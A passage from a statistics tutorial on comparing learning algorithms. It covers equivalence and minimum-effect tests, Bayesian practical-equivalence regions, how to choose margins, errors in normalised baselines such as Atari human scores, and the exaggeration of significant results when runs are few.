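A large positive $T_-$ is evidence that the gap is above −δ, and a large negative $T_+$ is evidence that it is below δ. Both have to be significant in one-sided tests at the 5% level to conclude that the gap lies between −δ and δ. The larger of the two p-values is the p-value of the whole procedure.

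Each test can use the full 5% error rate here because the researcher claims equivalence only if both tests succeed. If the true gap is δ or more, a claim of equivalence requires a false positive in the test against δ, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other test to succeed as well can only lower that rate. Equivalently, the researcher can claim equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −δ and δ. The interval covers 90% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% on one side.

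Knopov and Shvai's example comes from image classification, but the test works for any experiment that gives one score per run. They compared two ways of training a model to recognise unfamiliar kinds of images. The score was the AUROC, which is the probability that the model rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over two runs each, one method scored 0.702 and the other 0.708. They set the margin at 0.01 because a smaller gain would not have justified the work of implementing and tuning the newer method.

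The observed gap was 0.0056 and its standard error 0.0080, which gives $T_- = 1.95$ and $T_+ = -0.55$. With so few runs, there were only 1.2 degrees of freedom, so showing equivalence would have required $T_-$ above about 4.7 and $T_+$ below about −4.7. The p-value was 0.33, and the 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, nearly four times the width of the equivalence range from −0.01 to 0.01. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence that the methods perform almost identically, even though their averages look that way.

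The experiment also had almost no chance of succeeding. Knopov and Shvai simulated it with the observed amount of noise and two methods that were exactly equal. Two runs of each were enough to establish equivalence about 3% of the time, and only when the runs happened to agree unusually well. To find how many runs would be enough, they derived an approximate formula. For 80% power, when the true gap is zero, it comes to

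$$n \approx 17\left(\frac{\tau}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each method, where τ is the standard deviation between runs. With a small correction for estimating τ from few runs, their experiment needed twelve. Halving the margin to 0.005 raises this to 45. The same formula gives about 113 runs of each DDPG variant to show that two equally good algorithms are within 500 points of each other on HalfCheetah.

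Twelve runs is a best case, because it assumes that the methods are identical. If the true gap were the observed 0.0056, twelve runs would succeed 36% of the time, and 80% power would take about 42 runs. The estimate of τ is also very uncertain because it comes from only four runs. Given that uncertainty, Knopov and Shvai put the required number anywhere from four to several thousand, and treat twelve as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

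They then checked the method on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers, all trained with the same code but different seeds. Two groups of runs drawn at random from this collection have a true gap of zero, and adding δ to every score in one group puts the gap exactly on the margin. At the margin, the test wrongly declared equivalence at most 5.5% of the time. In one check with a true gap of zero, the formula predicted 83% power with twelve runs, and the actual figure was 79%. A few of the networks scored far below the rest, so this is a reasonably demanding check for reinforcement learning, where runs also fail occasionally.

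Estimating τ from a pilot of five runs per method, as a researcher would have to do in practice, gave worse results. Experiments planned for 80% power achieved 60% to 66%, because two thirds of the pilots led to too few runs. Small pilots usually understate the spread, and most of these pilots contained none of the rare bad networks. Planning with the upper end of a confidence interval for τ brought the power back to about 80% but required more runs.

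### Four possible verdicts

A researcher who has fixed a margin can combine the minimum-effect test, the equivalence test and the ordinary test against zero. The conclusion depends on where the confidence interval for the gap lies relative to zero and the margin.

| Position of the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The 95% interval lies entirely above δ or entirely below −δ | One algorithm is better by more than the margin |
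| The 90% interval lies entirely between −δ and δ | Practically the same |
| Neither of the above, but the 95% interval excludes zero | Different, by an undecided amount |
| None of the above | Undecided |

With a margin of 500, the ten-run DDPG comparison gets the third verdict. Noise in the weights gave better results than noise in the actions, but the advantage could be larger or smaller than 500 points. The five-run comparison is undecided because its interval ran from −360 to 3,130.

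Two algorithms can be practically the same even when the gap between them is not zero. Reveron-Fonseca's network with memory had a small, statistically significant lead over the one that received the time step, but the whole interval for that lead lay well inside his margin of 15 points, so the two networks were practically the same by his standard.

Running several tests on the same data usually requires a correction, but this combination needs none beyond the 0.025 threshold. Isager and Fitzgerald call the combination of minimum-effect and equivalence tests three-sided testing, and credit it to a 2010 paper by Goeman, Solari and Stijnen. If the true gap is inside the margin, the only possible false verdicts are that one algorithm or the other is better by more than δ, and each has a probability of at most 2.5%. If the true gap is above δ, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the algorithms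 are practically the same, or that the gap is below −δ. Either mistake requires the upper end of the 90% interval to fall below δ, which happens at most 5% of the time. The total error rate therefore stays within 5% wherever the true gap lies, and adding the test against zero doesn't change this. With small samples these rates are approximate, because Welch's test is approximate.

Isager and Fitzgerald also warn against leaving out the minimum-effect test. Some researchers run only the test against zero and the equivalence test, and take "significant, but not equivalent" to mean that the difference is large. That result only means that the difference isn't zero and that the experiment couldn't show it to be small. The DDPG comparison with a margin of 500 is an example of such a result.

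For inconclusive results, they suggest collecting more data until there is a clear verdict. But testing again after every new batch of runs gives chance more opportunities to produce a false verdict, unless the test is designed for repeated looks. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) develops such a test for claims about a margin. Even with such a test, if the true gap is very close to δ, it takes a very large number of runs to establish which side of the margin it is on, and if the gap equals δ exactly, no number is enough.

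### The Bayesian alternative

All of these tests control how often a researcher makes a false claim. Bayesian methods instead give the probability that algorithm A is better than algorithm B by more than the margin. The researcher starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible gaps between the algorithms, and updates it with the results to get the posterior. The share of the posterior between −δ and δ, called the region of practical equivalence, is the probability that the algorithms are practically the same. The shares above and below that region are the probabilities that one or the other is better by a practical amount.

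Benavoli and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers should replace ordinary significance tests with Bayesian tests that include a region of practical equivalence. They compared five classification algorithms in pairs on 54 datasets, making 540 comparisons. They treated two algorithms as practically equivalent if their accuracies differed by no more than one percentage point, and accepted a conclusion if its probability was above 0.95.

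| Ordinary test against zero | Practically different | Practically the same | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199 comparisons) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341 comparisons) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

Of the significant differences, 29% were not clearly large enough to matter. In 22% of the non-significant comparisons, the two algorithms could be judged practically the same. One pair, a decision tree and a slightly modified version of it, accounted for 40 of these 74 cases.

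The benefit in this comparison comes mostly from the margin, so it is a weaker argument for Bayesian statistics than it seems. Benavoli and colleagues used a prior that makes the posterior numerically identical to the t-distribution in the ordinary test. An equivalence test with the same margin would therefore have led to nearly the same conclusions about practical equivalence. Lakens also says in the chapter that the two approaches give very similar results when the prior is broad.

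For the ten-run DDPG data, a flat prior, which treats all gaps as equally plausible beforehand, gives a probability of about 0.96 that the true gap is above 500 and about 0.85 that it is above 1,000. These probabilities are more informative than the verdict "different, by an undecided amount". The first also passes the 0.95 threshold, while the minimum-effect test with the same margin failed. The results differ mainly because the thresholds differ in strictness, rather than because of the underlying philosophy. Requiring a probability of 0.95 in one direction corresponds to a one-sided test at 5%, while the minimum-effect test allows only 2.5% on each side.

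But with only ten runs, the probabilities depend quite a lot on the prior. Most tweaks to exploration probably don't change the score by thousands of points. A researcher could express this with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000. The probability that the gap is above 500 then falls to about 0.92, which is too low for a verdict. The prior matters less when there is more data. When Benavoli and colleagues pooled all 54 datasets, moving the prior from one extreme to the other only changed the probability that one classifier was practically better than another from 0.89 to 0.90.

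A prior helps if it contains real information, such as results from earlier comparisons of similar algorithms. But with a prior, a threshold of 0.95 no longer guarantees any particular rate of false claims. Lakens's chapter recommends that researchers who use such thresholds simulate their procedure to find out how often it goes wrong, or publish the whole posterior and make no yes-or-no claim.

### Are margins arbitrary?

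The analyst has to choose δ, and a different choice can change the test's conclusion. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), which advocates margins, acknowledges that no limits are uniquely correct and that analysts have to set them from experience. But a researcher who tests against zero is also using a margin of zero, and it is hard to think of an application in which every difference matters, however small.

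The objection applies more strongly to how researchers choose margins in practice. Riesthuis and Cribbie reviewed 42 psychology articles that used minimum-effect tests and found 60 different margins. Researchers gave no justification for 17 of them. For another 15, they relied on the sizes of effects in earlier studies, which Riesthuis and Cribbie advise against because a typical effect may be too small to matter or much larger than an effect needs to be to matter. Researchers set six of the margins after the study, and it was unclear when they had set ten others. They seem to justify margins for equivalence tests even less often. An earlier review that Riesthuis and Cribbie cite found a justification in only 23 of 122 studies.

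A margin chosen after the results are in offers almost no safeguard. With the DDPG data, someone who wants to find a practical difference can do so by choosing a margin of 400. Writing the margin down before the runs prevents this, and so does basing it on a decision that doesn't depend on the results. Knopov and Shvai base theirs on such a decision, since they argue that a gain below 0.01 wouldn't justify the extra work, though they admit that they adopted the margin only when analysing the data. For a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the margin might be the smallest improvement in return that would justify doubling the training time. If scores are relative to an approximate baseline, the margin also has to allow for the baseline's error.

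The margin is best stated in the units of the score. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* points out that a margin in standard deviations makes the test slightly biased, because the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the same data. In reinforcement learning, it would also make the margin wider for algorithms with more erratic training, even though erratic training has no bearing on how large an improvement is worth having. Fields can also develop conventions for the margin. Benavoli and colleagues used 0.01 for classification accuracy, and Wainer (2016), in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, used 0.0112 for the error rate. But a convention from classification can't be applied to returns, whose scale differs between environments.

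When no margin is defensible, a researcher can report the margins at which the conclusion changes, so that readers can apply their own. For the ten-run DDPG comparison, these are 420, the lower end of the 95% interval, and about 2,630, the upper end of the 90% interval. Noise in the weights is better by a practical amount if the margin is below 420, the variants are practically the same if it is above 2,630, and the result is undecided in between. Ferrara did this for his language models and reported the tightest margin his data could support. The models' ability to detect changes to their own computation was within 0.15 percentage points of AUROC of guessing, which is small by almost any standard. The DDPG result is much less conclusive, because most plausible margins fall between 420 and 2,630.

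A rival approach sets the margin without judging how large a difference matters. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, proposes using the smallest effect that existing studies could detect. In Simonsohn's version, which Lakens's chapter describes, someone repeating an experiment sets the margin at the effect that the original had a 33% chance of detecting. This works well for checking whether an earlier study could have found what it claimed to find, but it is a poor way to decide whether two learning algorithms are practically the same. If the original experiment had five runs of each algorithm, the margin would be about 1.1 standard deviations, which on HalfCheetah is around 1,400 points. A gap just below that would count as negligible, although it is more than a third of the first DDPG variant's average score.

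## Why scores against approximate baselines need a margin

A comparison can need a margin to allow for errors in the reference scores, regardless of how much a difference matters. Returns in different environments have different scales, so researchers use reference scores to rescale them before averaging. These scores are often estimates, and an error in one can make two equally good algorithms seem to differ. With enough runs, a test against zero will find that difference significant.

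### Normalised scores and their references

A normalised score places a raw score on a scale between a floor and a reference:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{reference} - \text{floor}}.$$

The floor is usually the score of an agent that acts at random, and the reference is the score of some good performance, so 0 means no better than random and 1 means as good as the reference. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual values for Breakout and other Atari games. In Breakout, they are 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human, so an agent that scores 16.1 gets 0.5.

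| Reference | Is it exact? |
|---|---|
| Known limits of the score | Yes |
| Optimal return, from value iteration | Yes, up to the solver's tolerance |
| Exact best response to a policy in a game | Yes, up to the solver's tolerance |
| Best known policy | No, it may fall short of the optimum by an unknown amount |
| Learned best response | No, it may miss some of the policy's weaknesses |
| Human or expert score | No, it depends on who played and for how long |
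| Another algorithm's mean score | No, it comes from a finite number of runs |

Value iteration starts with a guess of the return available from each state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the best achievable sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. It needs complete knowledge of the environment and a manageable number of states. A best response is the strategy that wins the most against a fixed opponent. The opponent's exploitability is how much more the best response wins than it could against perfect play. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes best responses exactly with linear programming, which avoids sampling error.

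A reference score can be noisy even when an exact solver found the optimal policy. Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2022), in *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, used value iteration to find optimal policies for twelve versions of FrozenLake, a grid that an agent has to cross without falling into holes. They reported each learning system's performance as a fraction of the optimal policy's. In two of the versions with slippery ice, one system averaged more than 1, which should be impossible. This happened because they had estimated the optimal policy's performance by playing 30 episodes from each starting cell. Their system also chose its best set of rules using the same kind of noisy test, which favours lucky results. Averaging the values that value iteration had already computed would have given a reference without sampling noise.

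Other reference scores are called "optimal" even though nobody computed them as optima. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) normalises returns on simulated humanoid tasks by "optimal" scores of 700, 800 or 1,200, which are thresholds for success.

### More runs don't remove the error

The observed gap between two normalised scores has three parts:

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{true gap} + \text{baseline error} + \text{sampling error}.$$

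More runs reduce the sampling error but not the error in the baselines. Suppose two algorithms are equally good, errors in their baselines add 0.02 to the gap between their scores, and scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows how often two tests would declare a difference under the normal approximation. The second is a minimum-effect test, which tests whether the gap is larger than the margin.

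| Runs of each algorithm | Standard error of the gap | Test against zero | Minimum-effect test, δ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.063 | 6% | 3% |
| 200 | 0.010 | 52% | 2.5% |
| 800 | 0.005 | 98% | 2.5% |

With five runs, noise hides the baseline error, and the test against zero works almost as it should. With 800 runs, the test is nearly certain to give the wrong answer. The p-value is correct in that the measured gap really does differ from zero, but the difference comes from error in the baselines.

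### How the error enters a comparison

In a single setting where both algorithms have the same floor and reference, a baseline error is mostly harmless. Subtracting one normalised score from the other gives

$$\frac{A - F}{R - F} - \frac{B - F}{R - F} = \frac{A - B}{R - F},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the raw scores, $F$ is the floor and $R$ the reference. The floor drops out of the numerator, and an error in the range $R - F$ only rescales the gap. It rescales the standard error by the same factor, so $t$ and the p-value of a test against zero stay the same. It does change the meaning of a margin in normalised units. A margin of 0.05 stands for 5 points if the range is 100 and for 2.5 points if it is 50, so in a single setting it is safer to fix the margin in raw points.

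Percentage improvements are an exception, because the floor doesn't cancel in them. *LLM-Explorer* (2025) adds a language model's advice on exploration to DQN. In the game Alien, this raised the average score over three runs from 245 to 268. The floor, which is the score from random play, is 228 and the human reference is 7,128, so the normalised score rose from 0.26% to 0.59%, which the paper reports as an improvement of 127%. If the floor were 10 points lower, the improvement would be about 83%, and if it were 10 points higher, about 300%.

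Separate baselines for each algorithm are more dangerous because their errors don't cancel. Researchers use separate baselines when they estimate exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) train a new opponent against each policy and record how much it wins. They tested the method on Leduc poker, which is small enough to compute the exact answer, and on a much larger poker game with simple policies whose exploitability is known. The table gives the total that best-responding opponents win across both seats.

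| Game and policy | Exact | Learned opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, random play | 4.74 | 4.07 |
| Leduc, trained with the algorithm A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 |
| Large poker game, always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Large poker game, always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 |

In Leduc, the two policies are almost equally exploitable, with a true gap of 0.04, but the gap measured with learned opponents was 0.39. In the larger game, the true gap was 0.83 and the measured gap was only 0.11. Playing more evaluation games against the same learned opponents would make these measurements more precise without correcting them.

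**Averaging over settings** can do damage even when the algorithms share every baseline. Dividing by the range gives each setting a weight, and an error in the range changes the weight. Suppose algorithm A is ahead of B by 10 points in one setting, where the range is 100, and behind by 6 in another, where it is 50. The average normalised gap is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{10}{100} - \frac{6}{50}\right) = -0.01,$$

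so B is slightly better on average. If a researcher misjudges the second range as 75, the second term shrinks to 0.08 and the average becomes +0.01, in favour of A. The sign changes once the assumed range passes 60, which is only 20% too high. The raw gaps here are exact, so no number of extra runs would help.

### From baseline error to margin

Let $m$ be the largest true gap that is negligible in practice, and $b$ a bound on how far baseline error can move the measured gap in either direction. If the true gap is no larger than $m$, the measured gap, leaving aside sampling error, can be at most $m + b$. A claim that one algorithm is better by a practical amount therefore needs the margin

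$$\delta = m + b.$$

With a practical-difference margin of $m = 0.03$ and a baseline-error bound of $b = 0.02$, the total margin is 0.05. The minimum-effect test then keeps its stated error rate for any baseline error within the bound, but the larger margin requires more runs. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a true gap of 0.10, 80% power takes about 32 runs of each algorithm at a margin of 0.03 and about 63 at a margin of 0.05, even if the baseline error is zero.

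An equivalence test needs the opposite correction. The measured gap could be 0.02 when the true gap is 0.04, so to show that the true gap is smaller than $m$, the measured gap has to be smaller than $m - b$. In the example, this reduces the margin from 0.03 to 0.01 and raises the number of runs needed for each algorithm from about 190 to about 1,700. If $b$ is as large as $m$, no number of runs can show that the algorithms are practically the same.

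The comparison determines how to calculate $b$ from the errors in the individual baselines. If each algorithm has its own baseline and each normalised score can be off by up to $E$ in either direction, $b$ is $2E$. Apart from noise in its evaluation games, a learned best response can only understate exploitability, so both errors have the same sign and $b$ is $E$.

Suppose we average over settings with shared baselines, and each assumed range is within a fraction $e$ of the true one. The true normalised gap in a setting is the measured one times the ratio of the assumed range to the true range, which lies between $1 - e$ and $1 + e$. The average can therefore be off by at most $e$ times the average absolute value of the measured normalised gaps. In the two-setting example, only the second range was wrong, by half of its true value, so the bound is $0.5 \times 0.08 / 2 = 0.02$. The measured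 average of 0.01 is smaller than that, so the comparison is undecided. Comparisons are most fragile when large wins and losses nearly cancel, because the average is then small but the bound is still large.

### Finding a bound

For a computed optimum, the bound comes from the solver's stopping rule. People often misread the tolerance as the error. If value iteration stops when no state's value changes by more than $c$ in a sweep, the values can still be off by

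$$\frac{\gamma\, c}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and $c = 0.001$, that is 0.099, about a hundred times the tolerance. Under a related rule in *Geometric Re-Analysis of Classical MDP Solving Algorithms* (2025), the resulting policy is within ε of optimal once the largest and smallest changes in a sweep differ by less than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. For an ε of 0.01 and the same γ, that threshold is about 0.0001.

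Without discounting, ordinary value iteration has no such guarantee. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) warns that the usual stopping rule can give significantly wrong results when values change slowly, including on practical benchmarks. But *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) reports that the result is still within the tolerance on most case studies. Both papers present variants that compute both an upper and a lower bound, and the gap between them limits the error.

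Scores don need a margin for baseline error when the solver is accurate enough. *StratFormer* (2026), which studies how to exploit weak opponents in a small game, computes its equilibrium strategy to an exploitability below 0.000001. The least exploitable opponent in its evaluation has an exploitability of 0.15, so the baseline error is negligible by comparison.

If an exact solver is too slow for most settings, a researcher can run it on a few of them and see how far off the approximate baseline is. This has become easier for games with hidden information. With *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released software that computes exact exploitability in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for five games, each with between 6 and 27 million situations the players can tell apart. Before that, researchers mostly had to use much smaller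 games or let algorithms play each other, and the results of such matches are hard to interpret when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On the exact measure, general-purpose methods such as PPO did at least as well as the specialised algorithms that many researchers had thought necessary, though Rudolph and colleagues caution that they tested only five games and a limited range of hyperparameters.

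Exact solutions are available mainly for the easier settings, so the error on that subset may be a poor guide to the error elsewhere. In the small games that Timbers and colleagues tried, the learned opponent found at least 86% of the exact exploitability. In the larger poker game, it found only 69% for the policy that always calls, so an error bound of 14% based on the small games would have been too low. A bound from a subset therefore needs some allowance for larger settings, or at least a check that the error doesn't grow with the size of the setting.

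The third option is to compute the baseline several times with different seeds. If five attempts to find a near-optimal policy reach returns of 90, 94, 95, 95 and 96, the optimum is at least about 96, and a single attempt can fall short of it by 6 or more. But repeats reveal only error that varies between seeds. If all five policies miss the same shortcut, their returns will be similar but all too low. Rerunning with a much larger training budget, or with a different algorithm, is a better test for this kind of shared error.

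### Baselines from a handful of runs

When the baseline is another algorithm's mean score, it has sampling error. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), for example, describes scores relative to a Double DQN baseline averaged over five seeds. Researchers can easily forget that such a mean has a standard error once they write it into a formula.

Suppose a published baseline score is the mean of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new algorithm is exactly as good. Under the normal approximation, a test that treats the published mean as a constant will find a significant difference about 17% of the time with five runs of the new algorithm, and 76% of the time with 200. This happens because the test leaves out the baseline's standard error of 0.045, which more runs of the new algorithm don't reduce.

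Every comparison with the baseline also shares this error. If the five baseline runs scored low by chance, ten new algorithms that are no better than the baseline will all tend to look better. Their agreement is not strong evidence of an improvement, because all ten are compared with the same five runs.

If the baseline's individual scores are available, the analysis should include their sampling error directly instead of covering it with a margin. Welch's test accounts for the sampling error of both groups if the researcher enters the baseline as five runs instead of as a constant. For an average over settings, a bootstrap should resample the baseline's runs along with the new ones, so that the interval also reflects uncertainty in the ranges. More baseline runs then help. The margin is for the error that remains, such as error from a poorly tuned baseline or a solver that stops early.

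### Human scores on Atari

The best-known normaliser in reinforcement learning is the human score on Atari games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the benchmark, already questioned its use, noting that people often play without trying to maximise their score and bring prior knowledge that a program lacks. The paper also shows why a random agent's score is not enough on its own. In Freeway, that score is close to 0, so dividing by it turns results of 10 to 20 points into thousands.

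The usual human scores come from the 2015 DQN paper, and later authors disagree about what sort of player they represent. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* calls the player professional, while *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the baseline as a human with two hours of play. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) calls it a beginner baseline and proposes using world records instead. On the usual scale, where the human score is 100%, the records have a median of about 4,400%, compared with about 200% for Rainbow, then the leading algorithm. Measured against the records, Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two of 58 games.

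The choice of reference still has this effect on newer agents' scores. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* reports that an agent called LBC averages 11,236% of the human score, but 76.67% when world records are the reference and extreme scores are capped. World records aren't a neutral replacement, because a record is the best of many attempts, often after hours of play, while an agent's score is an average over episodes.

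When comparing two algorithms, the main problem is that human scores affect how much each game counts. The range between random and human play is 12 points in Boxing and about 42,000 in Seaquest, so a lead of 6 points in Boxing counts as much as 21,000 in Seaquest. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) found that normalisation obscures the differences between methods in games with very high human scores, so it also reports scores relative to DQN. *The Reactor* (2017), by contrast, notes that the mean gives extra weight to games that computers play well and humans play badly. Medians and interquartile means limit the influence of such games, but the ranges still determine where each game falls in the order.

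Time limits add another inconsistency. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that in games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. A 30-minute limit then gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit, although the agent plays no better. Comparing normalised scores from papers with different limits therefore amounts to using separate baselines, even if both papers use the same table of human scores.

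Papers still use these references. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) takes its human scores from a 2020 paper. *ANO* (2026) uses the 2015 scores for most Atari games but human references of 3,000, 4,000 and 3,000 for three others. For simulated robots, it uses the algorithm TD3 as the "expert", taking TD3's scores from one paper and most of the random scores from another. A common table makes papers easier to compare and is fine as a convention, but it is a mistake to read a score of 1 as human ability or to treat the resulting average as the natural way to weight the games.

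### When the reference is one of the algorithms

Using an algorithm as the reference avoids having to define human ability, but the choice of reference can determine which algorithm ranks first. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues warn in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) that averaging performance ratios can rank algorithms arbitrarily. The following invented example shows how, with a floor of zero in both settings.

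| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Average relative to A | Average relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 10 | 20 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Algorithm B | 20 | 10 | 1.25 | 1 |

Each algorithm is 25% better on average when the other is the reference. All four scores are exact, so the weights alone cause this. A geometric mean, which multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root, gives 1 in every case. Jordan and colleagues accept that it removes this problem, but it doesn't make a given percentage gain equally hard to achieve in every environment.

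Scaling by the worst and best algorithm in the comparison has a similar weakness. Suppose three algorithms score 80, 90 and 100, which become 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding a fourth that scores −900 turns them into 0.98, 0.99 and 1, so the setting then has little effect on how the three compare on average. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) normalises the payoffs of language models in simple games by limits specific to each game, but normalises cost by the cheapest and most expensive of the ten models it compares. Since the final score combines the two, adding one very expensive model could change the order of the other ten.

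Jordan and colleagues (2020) treat the choice of reference as a game in which one player picks an algorithm and an opponent picks the environment and reference that make it look worst. The resulting weights replace a single fixed reference and prevent an algorithm from winning merely because the reference suits it. But the researcher has to estimate these weights from the same noisy runs. In a follow-up, *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) found that with 100 runs per algorithm and environment, the confidence intervals were about 0.183 wide with such weights and 0.150 with equal ones.

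### Baselines of unknown quality

A margin protects against an error only if the error has a known bound. If nobody knows how accurate the baseline is, the formula has no value for $b$, and choosing a number that seems large enough only hides the problem. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) tests agents on altered Atari games and assumes that a human would score the same as on the originals, though it acknowledges that testing people on the altered games would be the correct approach. The assumption may be nearly right for a change of colour but badly wrong for a change in the rules.

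Measuring the baseline is the best remedy, though it takes a separate experiment. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, recruited 128 people online to play 15 Atari games and one variation of each. The players practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played each version for 15 minutes. The researchers avoided professional players because they wanted to know how well ordinary people adapt to a change, so their results are a suitable reference for that question but not for the limits of human skill.

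When measurement is impossible, a researcher can instead report how wrong the baseline would have to be to change the conclusion. In the two-setting example, a 20% error in one range is enough to reverse the sign of the average, so the result is unreliable unless that range is known more accurately. If the average keeps its sign despite tenfold errors in every range, the baseline's accuracy hardly matters for deciding which algorithm is better. An algorithm that is ahead in every setting always passes this test, because its average lead is positive whatever the ranges are.

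## What few runs do to a result, and how many are needed

Even with exact baselines, many experiments have too few runs to keep the sampling error small. *AdaStop* counted the runs in reinforcement-learning papers from ICML 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 18 papers that used the MuJoCo simulated robots, 11 had three to five runs and only three had more than ten. With five runs of each algorithm, Welch's test reliably detects only gaps of about two standard deviations or more. It often misses smaller gaps, and when it does detect one, the measured gap is usually much larger than the true gap.

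### Significant gaps are exaggerated

Suppose the true gap is half a standard deviation and each algorithm has five runs. The standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2/5} \approx 0.63$ standard deviations. Even if the researcher knows the spread exactly, the observed gap has to exceed $1.96 \times 0.63 \approx 1.24$ standard deviations to be significant. Every significant estimate is therefore either at least about 2.5 times the true gap or has the wrong sign. The table shows how this changes with more runs.

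| Runs of each algorithm | Power | Smallest significant estimate, relative to the true gap | Average significant estimate, relative to the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 20% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 35% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 63 | 80% | 0.7 | 1.1 |

In practice, the researcher estimates the spread from the same runs. If those runs happen to vary little, an estimated difference below 1.24 standard deviations can be significant, so a significant estimate can be less than 2.5 times too large. But the average exaggeration hardly falls. With five runs, a t-test has about 11% power, and its significant estimates are still about three times too large on average.

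Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio, or type M (magnitude) error. They also define a type S (sign) error, a significant estimate that has the wrong sign. In the five-run example, about 3% of significant results would favour the worse algorithm. For estimates with bell-shaped errors, exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and sign errors when it is below about 10%.

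To calculate both errors, a researcher assumes a true gap and uses the experiment's standard error to work out what would happen if the experiment were repeated many times. The assumed gap must come from outside the data, because an estimate that has passed a significance test is probably too large and would make the experiment look more powerful than it was. Gelman and Carlin's example is a survey of nearly 3,000 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child (p = 0.015). The standard error was 3.3 points, and earlier research on sex ratios made a true difference above 1 point very unlikely. If the true difference were 1 point, 19% of significant results would have the wrong sign, and significant estimates would on average be eight times the true size.

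In the five-run comparison of DDPG variants on HalfCheetah, the standard error was 745, so only a gap above about 1,740 points could have been significant. If the true gap had been 1,000, a significant result would have overstated it by at least 74%.

Statisticians disagree about how useful it is to calculate these two errors. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, writes that he wouldn't normally use the calculations, because he doesn't want to summarise data by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, since the 2014 article recommends the calculations both before and after collecting data. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that a minimum-effect test deals better with sign errors. For exaggeration, it recommends instead either correcting the estimate for bias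 or reporting the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that could have been significant (1,740 points in the DDPG example).

A minimum-effect test makes sign errors very rare, but it makes exaggeration worse because the observed gap must be larger to pass. For example, with a true gap of 5 points, a standard deviation of 5, and 16 runs per algorithm, estimates that pass a test against zero average 5.6 points, while those that pass a test against a 2-point margin average 6.7. The claim that the gap exceeds the margin keeps its stated error rate, but the estimate is still too high on average.

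### Few runs often look too consistent

A small sample also tends to understate how much an algorithm's scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the variance calculated from five runs is correct on average, but it is too low in about 59% of samples, and the overestimates are typically larger than the underestimates. Taking the square root to get the standard deviation shrinks the large values most, so the standard deviation is about 6% too low on average.

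The t-test allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from few runs by requiring a larger observed gap. Planning formulas usually don't, so a small pilot can lead to far too few runs, as Knopov and Shvai found with image classifiers. Colas and colleagues calculated in 2018 that detecting a gap of 0.9 standard deviations with 80% power in a one-sided test takes 17 runs of each algorithm. They also calculated that if a five-run pilot underestimates both standard deviations by 40%, the formula gives only seven runs of each, and the experiment then has about 50% power.

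An error of 40% is plausible for one algorithm, since about 16% of five-run samples underestimate the spread by at least that much. But the example assumes this happens to both algorithms, which has a probability of only about 3%. If the two algorithms have the same true spread, pooling the pilots gives a steadier estimate, and a comparably unlucky pooled estimate would reduce the plan from 17 runs to about nine. Colas and colleagues recommend a pilot of 20 runs and then more runs than the formula suggests. That is sensible but demanding, since most papers use fewer than 20 runs for the whole experiment. Old runs of the baseline algorithm can often serve as the pilot for at least one side of the comparison.

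*CRAX*, the 2026 benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how quickly confidence intervals narrow as runs are added. It trained eight methods 20 times on each of eight tasks and expressed half the width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the mean score. Averaged over tasks, this half-width fell from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five, and only slowly after that. The benchmark's main results use ten runs, which gave half-widths of about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

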